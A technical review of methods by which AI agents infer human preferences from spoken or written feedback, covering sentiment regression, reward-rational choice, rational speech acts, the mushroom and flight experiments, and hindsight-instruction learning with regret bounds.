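| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 38.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 58.2 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 53.2 |

Human learners had scored 44.3 with a live teacher, so the pragmatic learner came within 1.5 points of them. Sumers and colleagues call this near-human performance, but the comparison is unfair to both sides. Human learners had the advantage of also seeing their scores, but they had to steer a robot by hand against the clock, while the agent only had to pick an action. The human average also includes pairs that failed to work together. A safer claim is that the agent learned about as much from a teacher's words as an average stranger recruited online.

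The evidence for differences between the agents is stronger. In a combined analysis of live and replayed games, the pragmatic learner beat the literal one by 7.8 points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9) and the network by 11.5 (3.7 to 19.4). The network and the literal learner were too close to tell apart. The benefit of live teaching also grew over the ten levels, as one would expect if teachers were adjusting their messages to what the agent did.

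The pragmatic learner did best on descriptive remarks, where it also had its largest lead over the literal learner, almost 18 points. Many descriptions only name a feature, and the pragmatic learner's two assumptions fill in the rest. The network did slightly better on praise and criticism than on descriptions. Both hand-built learners did worst on corrections, where the literal learner scored 16.7 and the pragmatic one 31.7. One likely reason is that a correction such as "top left" refers to a corner with both good and bad objects, and the rule for f counts all of them, although the teacher presumably meant only the good ones. Corrections were also rare, so these two scores are based on few messages.

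The network misread descriptions with a negative sentiment, such as a warning about a colour, because it had seen few of them. It also did far worse with messages from one teacher at a time (25.3) than with messages from many teachers (47.6). Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that it is vulnerable to individual habits of speech. This could be a problem for a household agent, which would hear mostly one or two people.

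### Where the model is fragile

Word lists were enough for such a small game. Sentiment is a deeper problem, because a sentence's sentiment doesn't always apply to the feature it mentions. "The summary misses the motive" is a negative sentence that mentions the motive, so a program that pairs the two would record a dislike of motives and leave them out next time. Comparisons cause a milder error. "Top left would have been better" scores +17, the same as "Keep it up excellent", although a corner can be better than a terrible choice and still be poor.

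Some useful remarks don't fit the equation. Under a code where squares gain or lose the most points, a teacher who typed that squares matter most would be right, but the agent could only raise the weights of all squares, including those that lose points. Descriptions of how the world works don't fit either. A robot's owner might say that the battery drains faster on carpet, which has nothing to do with whether the owner likes carpet. If carpet were a feature, the literal learner would take a neutral tone as evidence that carpet is worth nothing, and the pragmatic learner would take the remark as praise. Sumers and colleagues left such remarks to future work.

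They chose several constants by trying a range of values and keeping the best, and these constants matter. A noise variance of 0.5 means a standard deviation of about 0.7, on a scale from −30 to 30. "The light-blue squares are high valued" scores +13 and "Keep it up excellent" scores +17. That difference may reflect only a choice of adjective, but the model treats it as more than five standard deviations, so a single remark makes the learner very confident.

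The factor of 30 is odd too. No object in the game is worth more than 10 points, so no haul can have an average value of 17, and the 26.9 for pink in the worked example is impossible. The inflated scale doesn't change the ranking of the estimated weights, because doubling every sentiment doubles every weight. But it does reduce exploration. The uncertainty in Σ doesn't depend on the sentiments, so larger sentiments make the random draws matter less, and the agent settles on its early estimates sooner.

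Sumers and colleagues scaled f so that all kinds of remark would carry equal weight. But the scaling also discards how many objects the agent collected, so one pink square and five pink squares give the same f, although five are worth five times as much. If the teacher is more enthusiastic about the five, the agent will conclude that pink squares are better than they are. There is also little reason to think that praise, corrections and descriptions are equally reliable. If praise were the noisier signal, it should get less weight, which would lower the estimate for pink in the example.

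### What later work has replaced

Sumers's own group first addressed the assumptions about how people talk. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) replaces the hand-set +15 and −30 with a model of why a helpful speaker would choose one utterance over another. The model takes word meanings as known, and the paper leaves descriptions of how the world works to future work.

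The word lists and the fixed noise went in a system for robots and cars. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combined remarks with physical corrections, as when a driver turns the wheel away from some traffic cones and says "Stay away from the cones!" One query to a language model marks which features the remark concerns. Another proposes a shift d in each of those weights and gives its confidence, which the system converts into a noise variance s, small when the model is confident and large when it is not. For each feature i, the new weight is

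w_i ← w_i + (s_i Δφ_i + d_i) / (s_i / p_i + 1),

where Δφ_i is how much the physical correction changed that feature and p_i is how freely the weight may move. With a clear remark, s_i is near zero and the weight moves by d_i, as the words suggest. With a vague one, s_i is large and the weight moves by about p_i Δφ_i, as the steering suggests.

QuickLAP also handles unmentioned features differently. The 2021 pragmatic learner lowers their weights, whereas QuickLAP gives them a tiny p_i, so their weights barely change. That seems the safer way to read a remark about cones. But because QuickLAP updates each weight separately, it could not infer from "yellow is bad" that pink must be better.

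On one simulated road with a cone and a puddle, QuickLAP's error in the weights was 0.08, against 0.59 for an agent that learned from the steering alone. With simulated drivers, who spoke in terms of the car's features, a version that used only the language part of the update did about as well as the full method. With 15 non-expert drivers, the full method had the lowest error, partly because people said things like "move to the right lane", which matches no feature directly. One participant said "coin" for "cone", and the language model recovered the meaning because there was a cone in the road. The whole weighting depends on the language model's confidence being reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the model is most confident when it is most often right. Abi Nader and colleagues assume this and did not test it separately.

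QuickLAP still needs a list of features in advance, as does *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), in which a robot asks its user about features that earlier teaching left unclear. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that lets remarks change the list. When a user tells a robot carrying coffee not to spill it on a laptop, a language model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen it to all electronic devices, and drop a feature that no longer matters, such as distance from a bowl. FLEX then learns the weights from demonstrations. In seven small navigation problems, it scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored between 0.64 and 0.99.

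In the regression, the remark set the weights on fixed features, but in FLEX it sets the features and doesn't affect the weights. The paper acknowledges that if the user says "Stay *even further* away from the laptop", FLEX ignores the part about how much distance matters. FLEX also relies on the language model's common sense to widen or drop features, which works for preferences that most people share but fails for the personal or unusual ones that an owner most needs to explain.

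Two other approaches drop parts of the regression. *MAVRL* (2026) gives each type of feedback its own probability model, so the types need no common scaling, but it covers trajectories, comparisons, numerical ratings and termination times, not speech. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a language model writes the reward function as code and revises it based on the training results. Code can express rules that a weighted sum can't, such as a penalty that applies only at night. But the code has to run and match what the person meant, and it doesn't provide Σ, which measures the regression's uncertainty.

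In the QuickLAP and FLEX studies, people spoke only to correct the machine, never to make remarks like "good job", the most common kind in the shape game. The 2021 model therefore still covers a wider range of ordinary teaching than these two robot systems, though they improved on parts of it.

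## Inferring preferences from why the speaker chose those words

The regression takes the topic of a remark as given and learns from its tone. But the speaker also chooses the topic and the wording. An owner who finds the robot charging in the kitchen could say "Charge in the living room" or "Stay out of the kitchen", and the choice is evidence of whether the owner would accept the hall, which neither sentence mentions. To use that evidence, an agent needs a model of the speaker that includes what the person could have said but didn't.

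### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one formula for many kinds of feedback. They treat whatever a person does to teach or stop a robot as the choice of one option c from a set C. Each option has a grounding ψ(c), which is a *trajectory* (a course of behaviour from start to finish) or several trajectories with a probability for each. A person with reward weights w picks c with probability

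P(c | w) = exp(β R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. R(ψ(c)) is the reward of the trajectory, or the average reward if the option covers several. The number β says how reliably the person picks the best option. If two options are worth 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time when β is 1, 95% when β is 3, and half the time when β is 0.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from a modest assumption, that we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available reward on average. Many probability distributions are consistent with a given average shortfall, and the exponential one adds the least information beyond it. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β.

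Applying the formula to a kind of feedback requires specifying the choice set C and the grounding ψ. Comparisons are the easiest case, because the person sees two trajectories and picks one. With a physical correction, such as a push to a robot's arm, C contains every push the person could have given, and ψ maps each push to the robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the point where the person moved the arm. For praise and scolding, ψ maps praise to what the robot did and scolding to what the person expected it to do, so "Great job" is evidence that the behaviour was at least as good as expected. The robot has to guess the expected behaviour because it never observes it.

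For an instruction, C is the set of things the person might have said, and the grounding is a uniform distribution over the trajectories consistent with the words. "Avoid the rug" gives equal probability to every route that stays off the rug. A verbal correction such as "You should have gone to the living room" can be modeled the same way, as an instruction given after the behavior.

To apply the formula to the hall, suppose the robot can charge in the kitchen, the hall or the living room, and considers two kinds of owner equally likely. One only wants the robot out of the kitchen, and values the three rooms at 0, 2 and 2. The other wants it in the living room, and values them at 0, 0 and 2. The owner chooses between the two instructions, and β is 2.

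- For the owner who minds only the kitchen, "Stay out of the kitchen" leads to the hall or the living room, both worth 2. The other instruction is also worth 2, so this owner says each half the time.
- For the owner who wants the living room, "Stay out of the kitchen" is worth only 1 on average, because the robot might pick the hall. This owner says it about 12% of the time.

If the robot hears "Stay out of the kitchen", the odds are therefore about four to one that the owner doesn't mind the hall. Linguists use the term *pragmatic inference* for working out what a speaker means from their choice of these words over others. A robot that considered only which rooms the instruction permits would learn nothing about the hall.

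The inference depends on the owner having thought of both instructions. If "Charge in the living room" never occurred to the owner, the fact that they didn't say it isn't evidence of what they prefer. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a set of options nobody observes is risky for this reason, and that the formula won't fit every kind of feedback.

### Does "I don't like you in the kitchen" have a grounding?

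A description names no behaviour, so it is unclear which trajectories it should cover. The simplest option is to ground "I don't like you in the kitchen" in the same way as "Stay out of the kitchen", as every trajectory that avoids the room. This usually works, but if the only route to the charger goes through the kitchen, no trajectory to the charger is consistent with the remark, even though it still implies that the robot should cross quickly. The grounding also ignores how strongly the speaker feels, so remarks expressing mild dislike and horror would cover the same trajectories. Some descriptions don't pick out any trajectories. "Squares matter most" is a claim about the weights w, and it is true or false whatever the learner does.

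Sumers and colleagues avoided the problem in the regression by tying descriptions to features directly. For the kitchen remark, they suggest a negative reward when the robot and the person are both in the kitchen. That would leave the robot free to charge there at night.

Another of Jeon and colleagues' examples suggests a way to keep trajectories as the grounding. They also treat a hand-written reward function as a choice by its designer, and ground it in what the robot would do if it followed that function. A description can be read as a small piece of a reward function, so its grounding is whatever the robot would do if it believed the remark. This works for a robot that has to cross the kitchen as well as for one that can go round it.

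So a description is grounded in trajectories only indirectly, because its implications for them depend on what the robot already believes and which situations the speaker has in mind. Saying "I don't like you in the kitchen" is a good way to influence where the robot goes over the next year, but not to get it to a particular socket tonight.

### The rational speech acts framework

Jeon and colleagues note that their treatment of language is equivalent to an existing model from cognitive science, the *rational speech acts* framework. It has three parts, each built on the one before:

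- The *literal listener* knows only what words mean. After hearing u, it rules out every w of which u is false: L0(w | u) ∝ [1 if u is true of w, otherwise 0] × P(w).
- The *speaker* prefers remarks that have a good effect on the literal listener, as measured by a utility U: S1(u | w) ∝ exp(β U(u, w)).
- The *pragmatic listener* asks which w would have led the speaker to say u: L1(w | u) ∝ S1(u | w) × P(w).

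In the usual version, a remark has high utility if it leaves the literal listener confident of the truth, so U is the logarithm of L0(w | u). Sumers and colleagues give the example of Alice saying, "I ate some of the cookies." Suppose it is equally likely that she ate all of them or only a few. "Some" is literally true in both cases, so the literal listener gives each a probability of one half. If Alice had eaten them all, saying "all" would have doubled the probability that the literal listener gives to the truth, and with β = 1 she would have said "some" only a third of the time. If she had eaten a few, "some" would have been her only true option. The pragmatic listener therefore puts the probability that she left some cookies at 1 / (1 + 1/3), or three quarters.

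### Present and future reward

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues changed the speaker's goal. Their speaker chooses words for the reward the listener will earn by acting on them. In their example, a guide advises tourists on picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of a colour weight (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and a texture weight (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1). There are nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch has three of them.

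The guide can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is −2". A literal listener follows an instruction if the named mushroom is available and picks at random otherwise. It responds to a description by adopting the stated weight and treating the unmentioned features as worth 0 on average.

The *horizon* H is the number of mushrooms the tourist will pick after hearing the advice. The guide can see the first patch but not the other H − 1. The utility of a remark is

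U(u) = (1/H) × U_present(u) + (1 − 1/H) × U_future(u),

where U_present is the average reward the listener will get in the visible patch and U_future is the average over all the patches it might meet. With H = 1, only the visible patch counts. As H grows, that patch matters less and less.

Suppose the visible patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). The figures below are for a tourist who always takes the mushroom that looks best and breaks ties at random.

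| Remark | Visible patch | Later patches | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.50 | **0.73** | 0.85 |
| "Green is +2" | 0.00 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.64 | **0.96** |

The instruction gets the tourist the best mushroom in the visible patch, but only a third of later patches will contain a spotted red one. "Blue is −2" steers the tourist away from the worst mushroom in the visible patch and also helps later. "Green is +2" doesn't help in the visible patch, which has nothing green, but it is the most useful thing to know afterwards, so it is the best advice for a tourist who will visit four patches.

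Sumers and colleagues found the same shift when they simulated a speaker in all 84 possible patches. At H = 1, instructions earned 1.75 on average, the maximum possible. Descriptions came close, since with only three mushrooms a single feature often identifies the best one. With more mushrooms, instructions did better relative to descriptions, because the guide, unlike a teacher in the shape game, could always name the best action easily.

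### What a listener can infer from the advice

A pragmatic listener told to "take the spotted red one" learns about the value of features as well as which mushroom to take. If the guide was thinking only of this patch, spotted red must be better than solid red, so spots are worth more than a solid cap. It must also be better than spotted blue, so red is worth more than blue. Both conclusions help in patches with no spotted red mushroom. From a description, the listener infers that the unmentioned features probably have less extreme values, since otherwise the guide would have mentioned them. This is a milder assumption than the hand-built rule in the regression's pragmatic learner, which counted unmentioned features as bad.

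These inferences depend on H, which a listener usually doesn't know. Sumers and colleagues let the listener work it out along with the weights:

L1(w | u) ∝ Σ S1(u | w, H) × P(H) × P(w), summed over the possible values of H.

A short-sighted speaker tends to give instructions and a far-sighted one descriptions, so the form of the advice is evidence about H. A listener who hears an instruction infers that the speaker was probably comparing only the mushrooms in view, and so generalises cautiously.

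Jeon and colleagues make a similar point about feedback in general. In their simulation, a person watching a robot near lava could either correct its path or switch it off. When every available correction led through the lava, the person switched it off. A robot that considered the corrections the person could have made became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the shutdown.

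### The tourist experiment

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide, and 99 passed the comprehension and attention checks. Those 99 each advised 28 tourists, giving 2,772 pieces of advice. Each tourist would visit one, two or four patches, and the guide could see only the first. Participants composed their advice from drop-down menus offering nine instructions and 16 descriptions. They never learned how well the tourists did.

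People mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. Their choice of advice changed a lot between one patch and two, but little between two and four. Nearly all of the 99 participants used both kinds. Sumers and colleagues say 96 did, but their appendix gives 93, with three people who gave only instructions and three who gave only descriptions.

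The researchers then gave each piece of advice to several listeners and measured the average reward each listener would earn in later patches. They also measured each listener's regret when it combined the advice with its own experience, picking 25 mushrooms and updating its beliefs after seeing a noisy reward for each.

| Listener | Average reward in later patches | Regret after 25 actions |
|---|---|---|
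| No advice | not applicable | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

One piece of advice cut regret by about a fifth for the listener that inferred the horizon. The literal listener got roughly three quarters of that reduction, so that much came from having advice, and the rest came from reasoning about the speaker. The size of the reduction depends on how hard the task is to learn without advice. Sumers and colleagues call their settings arbitrary and expect advice to help more when the rewards are noisier.

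The listener that inferred H earned slightly more in later patches than the one given its value, even though the experimenters had set H. People evidently didn't follow the model exactly, so it helped to be able to treat some of them as more short-sighted than their instructions implied.

Pragmatic inference helped only with instructions, where it raised the average reward in later patches by 0.42 over the literal listener's. With descriptions, it lowered the reward by 0.07. A literal listener does badly with instructions partly because it never stops following them, and 57% of the instructions named a mushroom that wasn't the best of the nine. When told to take solid green mushrooms, the literal listener kept taking them even after its own experience suggested that spotted green ones were worth more.

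The small loss on descriptions arose because the pragmatic listener allowed for exaggeration that hardly ever occurred. In the model, the listener doesn't always take the mushroom that looks best. If told that spotted is +1, it prefers a spotted mushroom to one without spots by about 20 to 1, and if told that spotted is +2, by about 400 to 1. A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward should therefore exaggerate. The pragmatic listener expects this, and when it hears "spotted is +1" it gives some probability to +2. But people almost always chose the true value, even though the false one would have earned the tourist more.

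Based on the paper's averages, a listener that reasoned about instructions but took descriptions at face value would have earned just under 0.98, compared with 0.94. Sumers and colleagues did not test such a listener, though they suggest adding truthfulness to the speaker's goals. The design may have encouraged honesty a little. Eight of the trials were attention checks that forced a description of a given feature, and the researchers excluded people who didn't give the true value in at least seven. Those checks offered only −1 and +1, so they could catch a wrong sign but not exaggeration. The preference for truth seems real, but it comes from people choosing numbers in a menu, where a lie is easy to notice. People may be less exact in ordinary speech, such as when someone shouts "never, ever go in the kitchen."

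### Flights, and remarks that do two jobs

The menus also separated instructions from descriptions, which ordinary speech mixes. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied messages in people's own words. One player had hidden preferences over eight features of a flight, such as the airline, price and number of stops. This player saw three flights and told a partner which one to book. In later rounds, with new flights, the partner could either guess or ask for another message. Correct guesses earned points for both players and wrong ones lost points, so the first player had a reason to write messages that would still be useful in the next round.

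The 813 games produced 2,568 messages. Some applied only to the flights on offer, such as a request for the flight costing $64. Others described most of the player's preferences. Many, such as "one stop that is short", identified a flight and also revealed some of the player's preferences.

Lin and colleagues' speaker model is a weighted average:

P(u | w) = α × P_action(u | w) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | w).

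P_action is high for messages that would lead a listener to book the right flight from those on offer. P_reward is high for messages that people with weights w tend to write, whatever the flights. Lin and colleagues learned both parts from the players' messages. They describe α as the speaker's nearsightedness, and it plays much the same role as 1/H in the mushroom model. But the guide there weighs both goals when choosing a single remark, whereas this speaker in effect picks one goal at random and pursues only that.

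Suppose a user says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and the JetBlue flight is also the most expensive. An agent that learns only from the choice of flight will suspect that the user likes expensive flights. An agent that also considers why the user said "JetBlue" and not "the expensive one" will put more weight on the airline and stay unsure whether the user cares about price.

To test the inferred preferences, Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and checked how often the agent picked the one the user would want. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. With α = 0.5, the full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that used only the action part and 57.8% for one that used only the reward part. An agent that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the other five would get 60.2%. The test used only the 91 highest-scoring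 games, so the players were unusually good communicators.

Most of the benefit thus came from treating messages as descriptions, and adding the action gained only 1.3 points. The action became more useful as a game went on, because later messages mostly repeated the same one or two strong preferences, while each new choice of flight gave some evidence about all eight features.

Lin and colleagues also calculated that an agent that always picked the better of the two single-part models for each round would reach 62.9%. To do so, it would have to tell whether "i like the cheap jetblue flight" expresses a general liking for JetBlue or just identifies a flight. The listener that infers H had an easier version of this problem, because every remark it heard was plainly one kind or the other.

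### Language models in place of a speaker model

All these calculations need a list of things the speaker could have said. The mushroom guide had 25 options, and Lin and colleagues used the short messages in their training data, leaving out any with digits. But a person talking to a household robot can say anything. Abi Nader and colleagues concluded that it was "not feasible" to specify how people produce free-form remarks, so QuickLAP has a language model estimate the intended shift in the weights instead. The method still assumes a purposeful speaker, but it never explicitly compares the words with alternatives. If an owner says "stay out of the kitchen", any conclusion about the hall has to come from how the language model interprets the sentence.

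One could instead ask a language model for the missing probabilities. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes this approach for actions. A language model proposes several hypotheses about what an agent prefers. In a separate query for each hypothesis, it estimates how likely the agent would be to take each possible action if that hypothesis were true. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule to the results. Applied to remarks instead of actions, the same procedure would give a speaker model that works on free speech, provided the language model's estimates of what people say are reasonably accurate.

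*(RSA)^2* (2025) puts language-model probabilities into the rational speech acts framework to handle figurative speech, including irony. This matters for praise, since "Great job" said to a robot that has just knocked over a vase is not praise. On 25 ironic scenarios, a plain literal listener assigned the correct meaning a probability of 0.48, while versions that also modeled the speaker's rhetorical strategy all assigned it more than 0.8. On 25 sincere scenarios, the plain listener assigned the correct meaning 0.95 and the best of the extended versions 0.77. An agent using an extended version would therefore be less certain that a sincere owner's compliments were meant.

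Language models may also be poor speakers. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compares how well models produce responses with how well they judge whether a given response is appropriate, on three tasks that require pragmatic judgement. Many models were better judges than speakers, especially on questions that contain a false assumption. Most could recognise a reply that wrongly went along with the assumption much more reliably than they could avoid writing one. This evidence is indirect, because a speaker model for learning has to predict what a particular person would say, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that interprets remarks well can also predict them well.

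*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also drops the fixed list of features. It represents what a person wants as a set of goals written in ordinary sentences, which can grow, shrink or change during a conversation. For example, a user might ask for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, then rule out dairy. With a fixed w, the designer would have needed to include a weight for dairy before the conversation started.

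Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to propose candidate sets of goals after each stretch of dialogue and to drop the unlikely ones. In one version, the model then compares the sets in pairs and judges which is more likely, given what the user has said. The more likely set gets two winning points and the other gets two losing points. If the sets seem equally likely, each gets one winning point, and if they seem equally unlikely, each gets one losing point. A set's score is the fraction of its points that are winning points, so a set with four winning points and two losing points scores 4/6, or 0.67. The agent acts on sets that score high enough with little enough uncertainty, and can ask the user about the others.

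This score doesn't behave like a probability, because two incompatible sets of goals could both score 0.67 if they each beat the same weak rivals. Ma and colleagues present GOOD as an approximation, since exact inference is intractable when goals can be any sentence. They don't claim that it is optimal or that it converges on the right answer.

They tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding, and report that it matched users' intentions better than agents that kept no explicit list of goals. The users were language models playing assigned characters, and a language model also judged the results, with human ratings as a check on the judge. Simulated users may state their goals more plainly than real ones, which would make candidate goals easier to compare.

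## The view that a remark is a label on behaviour

An agent that has estimated the weights w still has to turn them into behaviour. In the shape game this meant comparing 124 totals. A language model that writes summaries can't compare every possible summary, and nobody can list in advance all the features that make one better than another. Another line of research therefore does without the reward function. It uses each remark to build a training example, made up of a request and a behaviour that fulfils it, and trains the policy to produce that behaviour when given that request.

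Training on such pairs is called *imitation learning*. It is simple and well understood, but a teacher normally has to make the pairs by demonstration, which takes skill. To demonstrate for a robot, the teacher has to know how to steer it. But most people can say what a robot just did, or what was wrong with a summary, without being able to do the job themselves.

### Describing what the agent did

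Suppose a robot's owner says "Charge in the living room", and the robot, which doesn't yet understand the words, ends up in the kitchen. The owner says, "That was charging in the kitchen." The robot still doesn't know how to reach the living room, but it now has a correct example of a different instruction, which it can use when someone wants it to charge in the kitchen. A *hindsight instruction* is a teacher's statement of the instruction that the agent's behaviour would have fulfilled. Some papers call it an activity description, a term that is easy to confuse with descriptive feedback. Descriptive feedback, such as "Yellow ones are bad", is a claim about what matters, while "That was charging in the kitchen" only reports what the robot did, which the owner may or may not have minded.

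*Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a training method. In each round, the agent receives a request x, produces a behaviour a, and receives a description u of that behaviour. It stores the pair (u, a) and adjusts its policy so that a becomes more likely when the request is u. It never sees a reward or a demonstration. The method works only if people describe behaviour in much the same language as they use for requests. It can also use phrases that requests share. If an agent told to "turn right, walk to the kitchen" ends up in the bedroom, it has failed, but the description "turn right, walk to the bedroom" still gives it a correct example of turning right.

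The agent also has to behave in ways that are worth describing. An untrained agent wanders about, and nobody asks for the kind of route it takes. The algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues, ADEL (Activity-Description Explorative Learner), therefore draws each behaviour from a mixture:

λ P_explore(a | s) + (1 − λ) P_policy(a | s, x).

The exploratory part ignores the request and produces sensible behaviour, such as routes through a house that don't hit walls or go in circles. A designer can write a program for this or train a model on unlabelled recordings. The other part is the agent's current attempt to carry out the request. It keeps the agent near the behaviour people want, so that if most requests are about the kitchen, most descriptions will be too. The weight λ on the exploratory part shrinks during training, as the agent's own attempts become more useful.

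Nguyen and colleagues tested ADEL on two tasks. In navigation, the agent followed directions through photographed homes and had to stop within three metres of the goal. In word editing, it carried out requests such as "replace all n with c" by writing a regular expression, a short formula for editing text. They compared ADEL with DAgger, an imitation method in which the teacher supplies the correct action at every point the agent reaches, and with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that got one score at the end of each attempt. The columns headed "responses" show how many times the teacher had to respond before the agent reached a success rate of 30% in navigation or 85% in word editing.

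| Method | Teacher provides | Navigation: success | Navigation: responses | Word editing: success | Word editing: responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Correct actions | 32.0% | 45,000 | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| REINFORCE | Success or failure | 20.5% | never reached | 0.0% | never reached |
| REINFORCE | Closeness to the goal | 11.3% | never reached | 0.0% | never reached |
| ADEL | A description | 31.9% | 406,000 | 89.0% | 573,000 |

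ADEL came close to imitation learning without demonstrations, but it needed five to nine times as many responses. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that descriptions take more or less work overall than demonstrations, since that depends on the teacher. For example, writing a regular expression is easy for a programmer but hard for most other people.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less clear-cut. ADEL also failed when Nguyen and colleagues removed the exploratory policy, with success rates of 0.0% and 0.2% on validation data. With the exploratory policy alone it reached 29.4% and 55.7%, and with an equal mixture 32.0% and 88.0%. So descriptions were not enough by themselves, and some of ADEL's lead over REINFORCE may come from the sensible behaviour that the exploratory policy supplied. On the other hand, REINFORCE received cleaner scores than people would give. In *Enriching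 Communication Between Humans and AI Agents*, a dissertation that includes the ADEL study, Nguyen (2022) also trained translation models on simulated ratings. The models' improvement fell by about 30% when the ratings varied as much as those of real people.

The teacher was a neural network, not a person, and had learned from human instructions. When the agent's behaviour was nearly right, it received a request that a person had written for the correct behaviour, so it got its most reliable labels when it was already doing well. At ten seconds each, the 406,000 descriptions would take about 1,100 hours, far more than an owner would put up with. The agents started from random parameters and had to learn English as well as the task, so an agent built on a pretrained language model would presumably need fewer descriptions.

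Nguyen and colleagues also proved that a version of ADEL converges, for tasks with a single decision. After t rounds of retraining, the average distribution of the agent's actions is within

(1/σ) √(2 ln |A| / t)

of the distribution that the requests call for, where |A| is the number of possible actions and σ measures how well the descriptions distinguish between them. If the teacher describes two actions in exactly the same words, σ is zero and the guarantee is empty. The proof assumes that the teacher's descriptions match people's requests perfectly and that each retraining finds the best possible fit. It doesn't say how many descriptions each retraining needs.

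### How much regret hindsight instructions allow

*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) gave the first regret bounds for this setting. In each round, the agent sees a situation s and an instruction x, gives a response a, and receives a hindsight instruction u that the teacher draws from a fixed distribution P(u | a, s). This distribution is also a speaker model, but it depends on what the agent did rather than on what the teacher wants. The agent receives samples from the distribution but can't look up its probabilities.

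The hidden reward is P(x | a, s), the probability that the teacher would have described the response with the very instruction the agent was given. Regret is then

Regret(T) = Σ [max over a′ of P(x | a′, s) − P(x | a, s)], for t = 1 to T.

Suppose a teacher who sees the robot charging in the kitchen says "charge in the kitchen" six times in ten and "plug in by the fridge" once in ten, and never says either about the living room. If the robot goes to the living room, its regret is 0.6 when the request was "charge in the kitchen" but only 0.1 when it was "plug in by the fridge". Mistakes therefore count for less when the request is worded unusually. The problem is worse for prohibitions. Hardly anyone who watched a robot charge in the hall would describe this as "stay out of the kitchen", so nearly every response to that request scores close to zero. Misra and colleagues considered other definitions.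 Using the logarithm of the probability could make regret infinite after a single mistake, and using the probability of the response given the instruction would require assuming how common each response is.

Their first result is negative. Let K be the number of possible responses. For every algorithm, there is a world in which its regret is of order √(KT). The proof uses a teacher who knows only two phrases, A and B. The teacher says A or B with equal probability for all but one response, and says A with probability 1/2 + √(K/T) for that one.

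With K = 100 and T = 10,000, that probability is 0.6. An agent asked for A should give the special response, and one asked for B should give any other. Telling a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.5 takes on the order of 100 trials, so testing all 100 responses takes about all 10,000 rounds. Until the agent finds the special response, it loses 0.1 each time the request is A. Formally, in at least one such world the regret is at least √(KT)/8, here 125, with a probability of at least 1/(4e), or about 9%.

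An ordinary bandit with K arms, where the agent sees only rewards, also has worst-case regret of order √(KT). Language gives no advantage in this world because a description of one response reveals almost nothing about the others. A robot that makes 20 moves with four options each has more than a trillion possible routes, so it could never try them all.

To do better, Misra and colleagues assume that descriptions have a simple structure. A vector φ(s, a) of d numbers summarises the response, another vector q(u) summarises the phrase, and

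P(u | a, s) = q(u) · φ(s, a).

Suppose d = 2, and the two numbers in φ measure how much a route is a kitchen route and how much it is a living-room route. A route that ends in the doorway between the rooms might have φ = (0.5, 0.5). If "go to the kitchen" has q = (0.6, 0), the teacher describes that route with this phrase 30% of the time. The agent knows φ and has to learn q. Each phrase has only two unknown numbers, however many routes there are, and a description of any route is evidence about them. The number d is the *rank* of the teacher's distribution.

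Their algorithm, LORIL (Learning in Low-Rank models from Instruction Labels), repeats three steps:

1. It finds the estimate q̂ that makes all the descriptions so far most probable.
2. It gives each possible response the score q̂(x) · φ(s, a) + b(s, a) and chooses the highest. The bonus b is large for responses unlike those the agent has already tried.
3. It adds the teacher's description of that response to its data.

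The bonus is proportional to √(φᵀ M⁻¹ φ), where M is the sum of φφᵀ over all past responses, plus 1/t times the identity matrix in round t. If the robot has tried only ten pure kitchen routes, the square root is about 0.3 for another kitchen route and 3.3 for a living-room route. The robot will probably try the living room, even if its current estimates favour the kitchen.

With high probability, the score is at least as high as the true value of the response, so the regret in a round can be at most twice the bonus of the chosen response. The bonuses shrink as the agent gathers data, and their sum grows only as the square root of T. Ignoring smaller factors, the regret is at most of order

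√(d T log(T |F| / δ)),

where F is the set of candidate functions that the agent considers for q, and 3δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of responses K no longer appears.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The teacher's distribution really is the product of q and φ, the true q is in F, and every candidate in F gives valid probabilities.
- The agent knows φ. Misra and colleagues suggest taking it from a pretrained model, and say that the problem becomes substantially harder if the agent has to learn it.
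- No vector is longer than a fixed bound.
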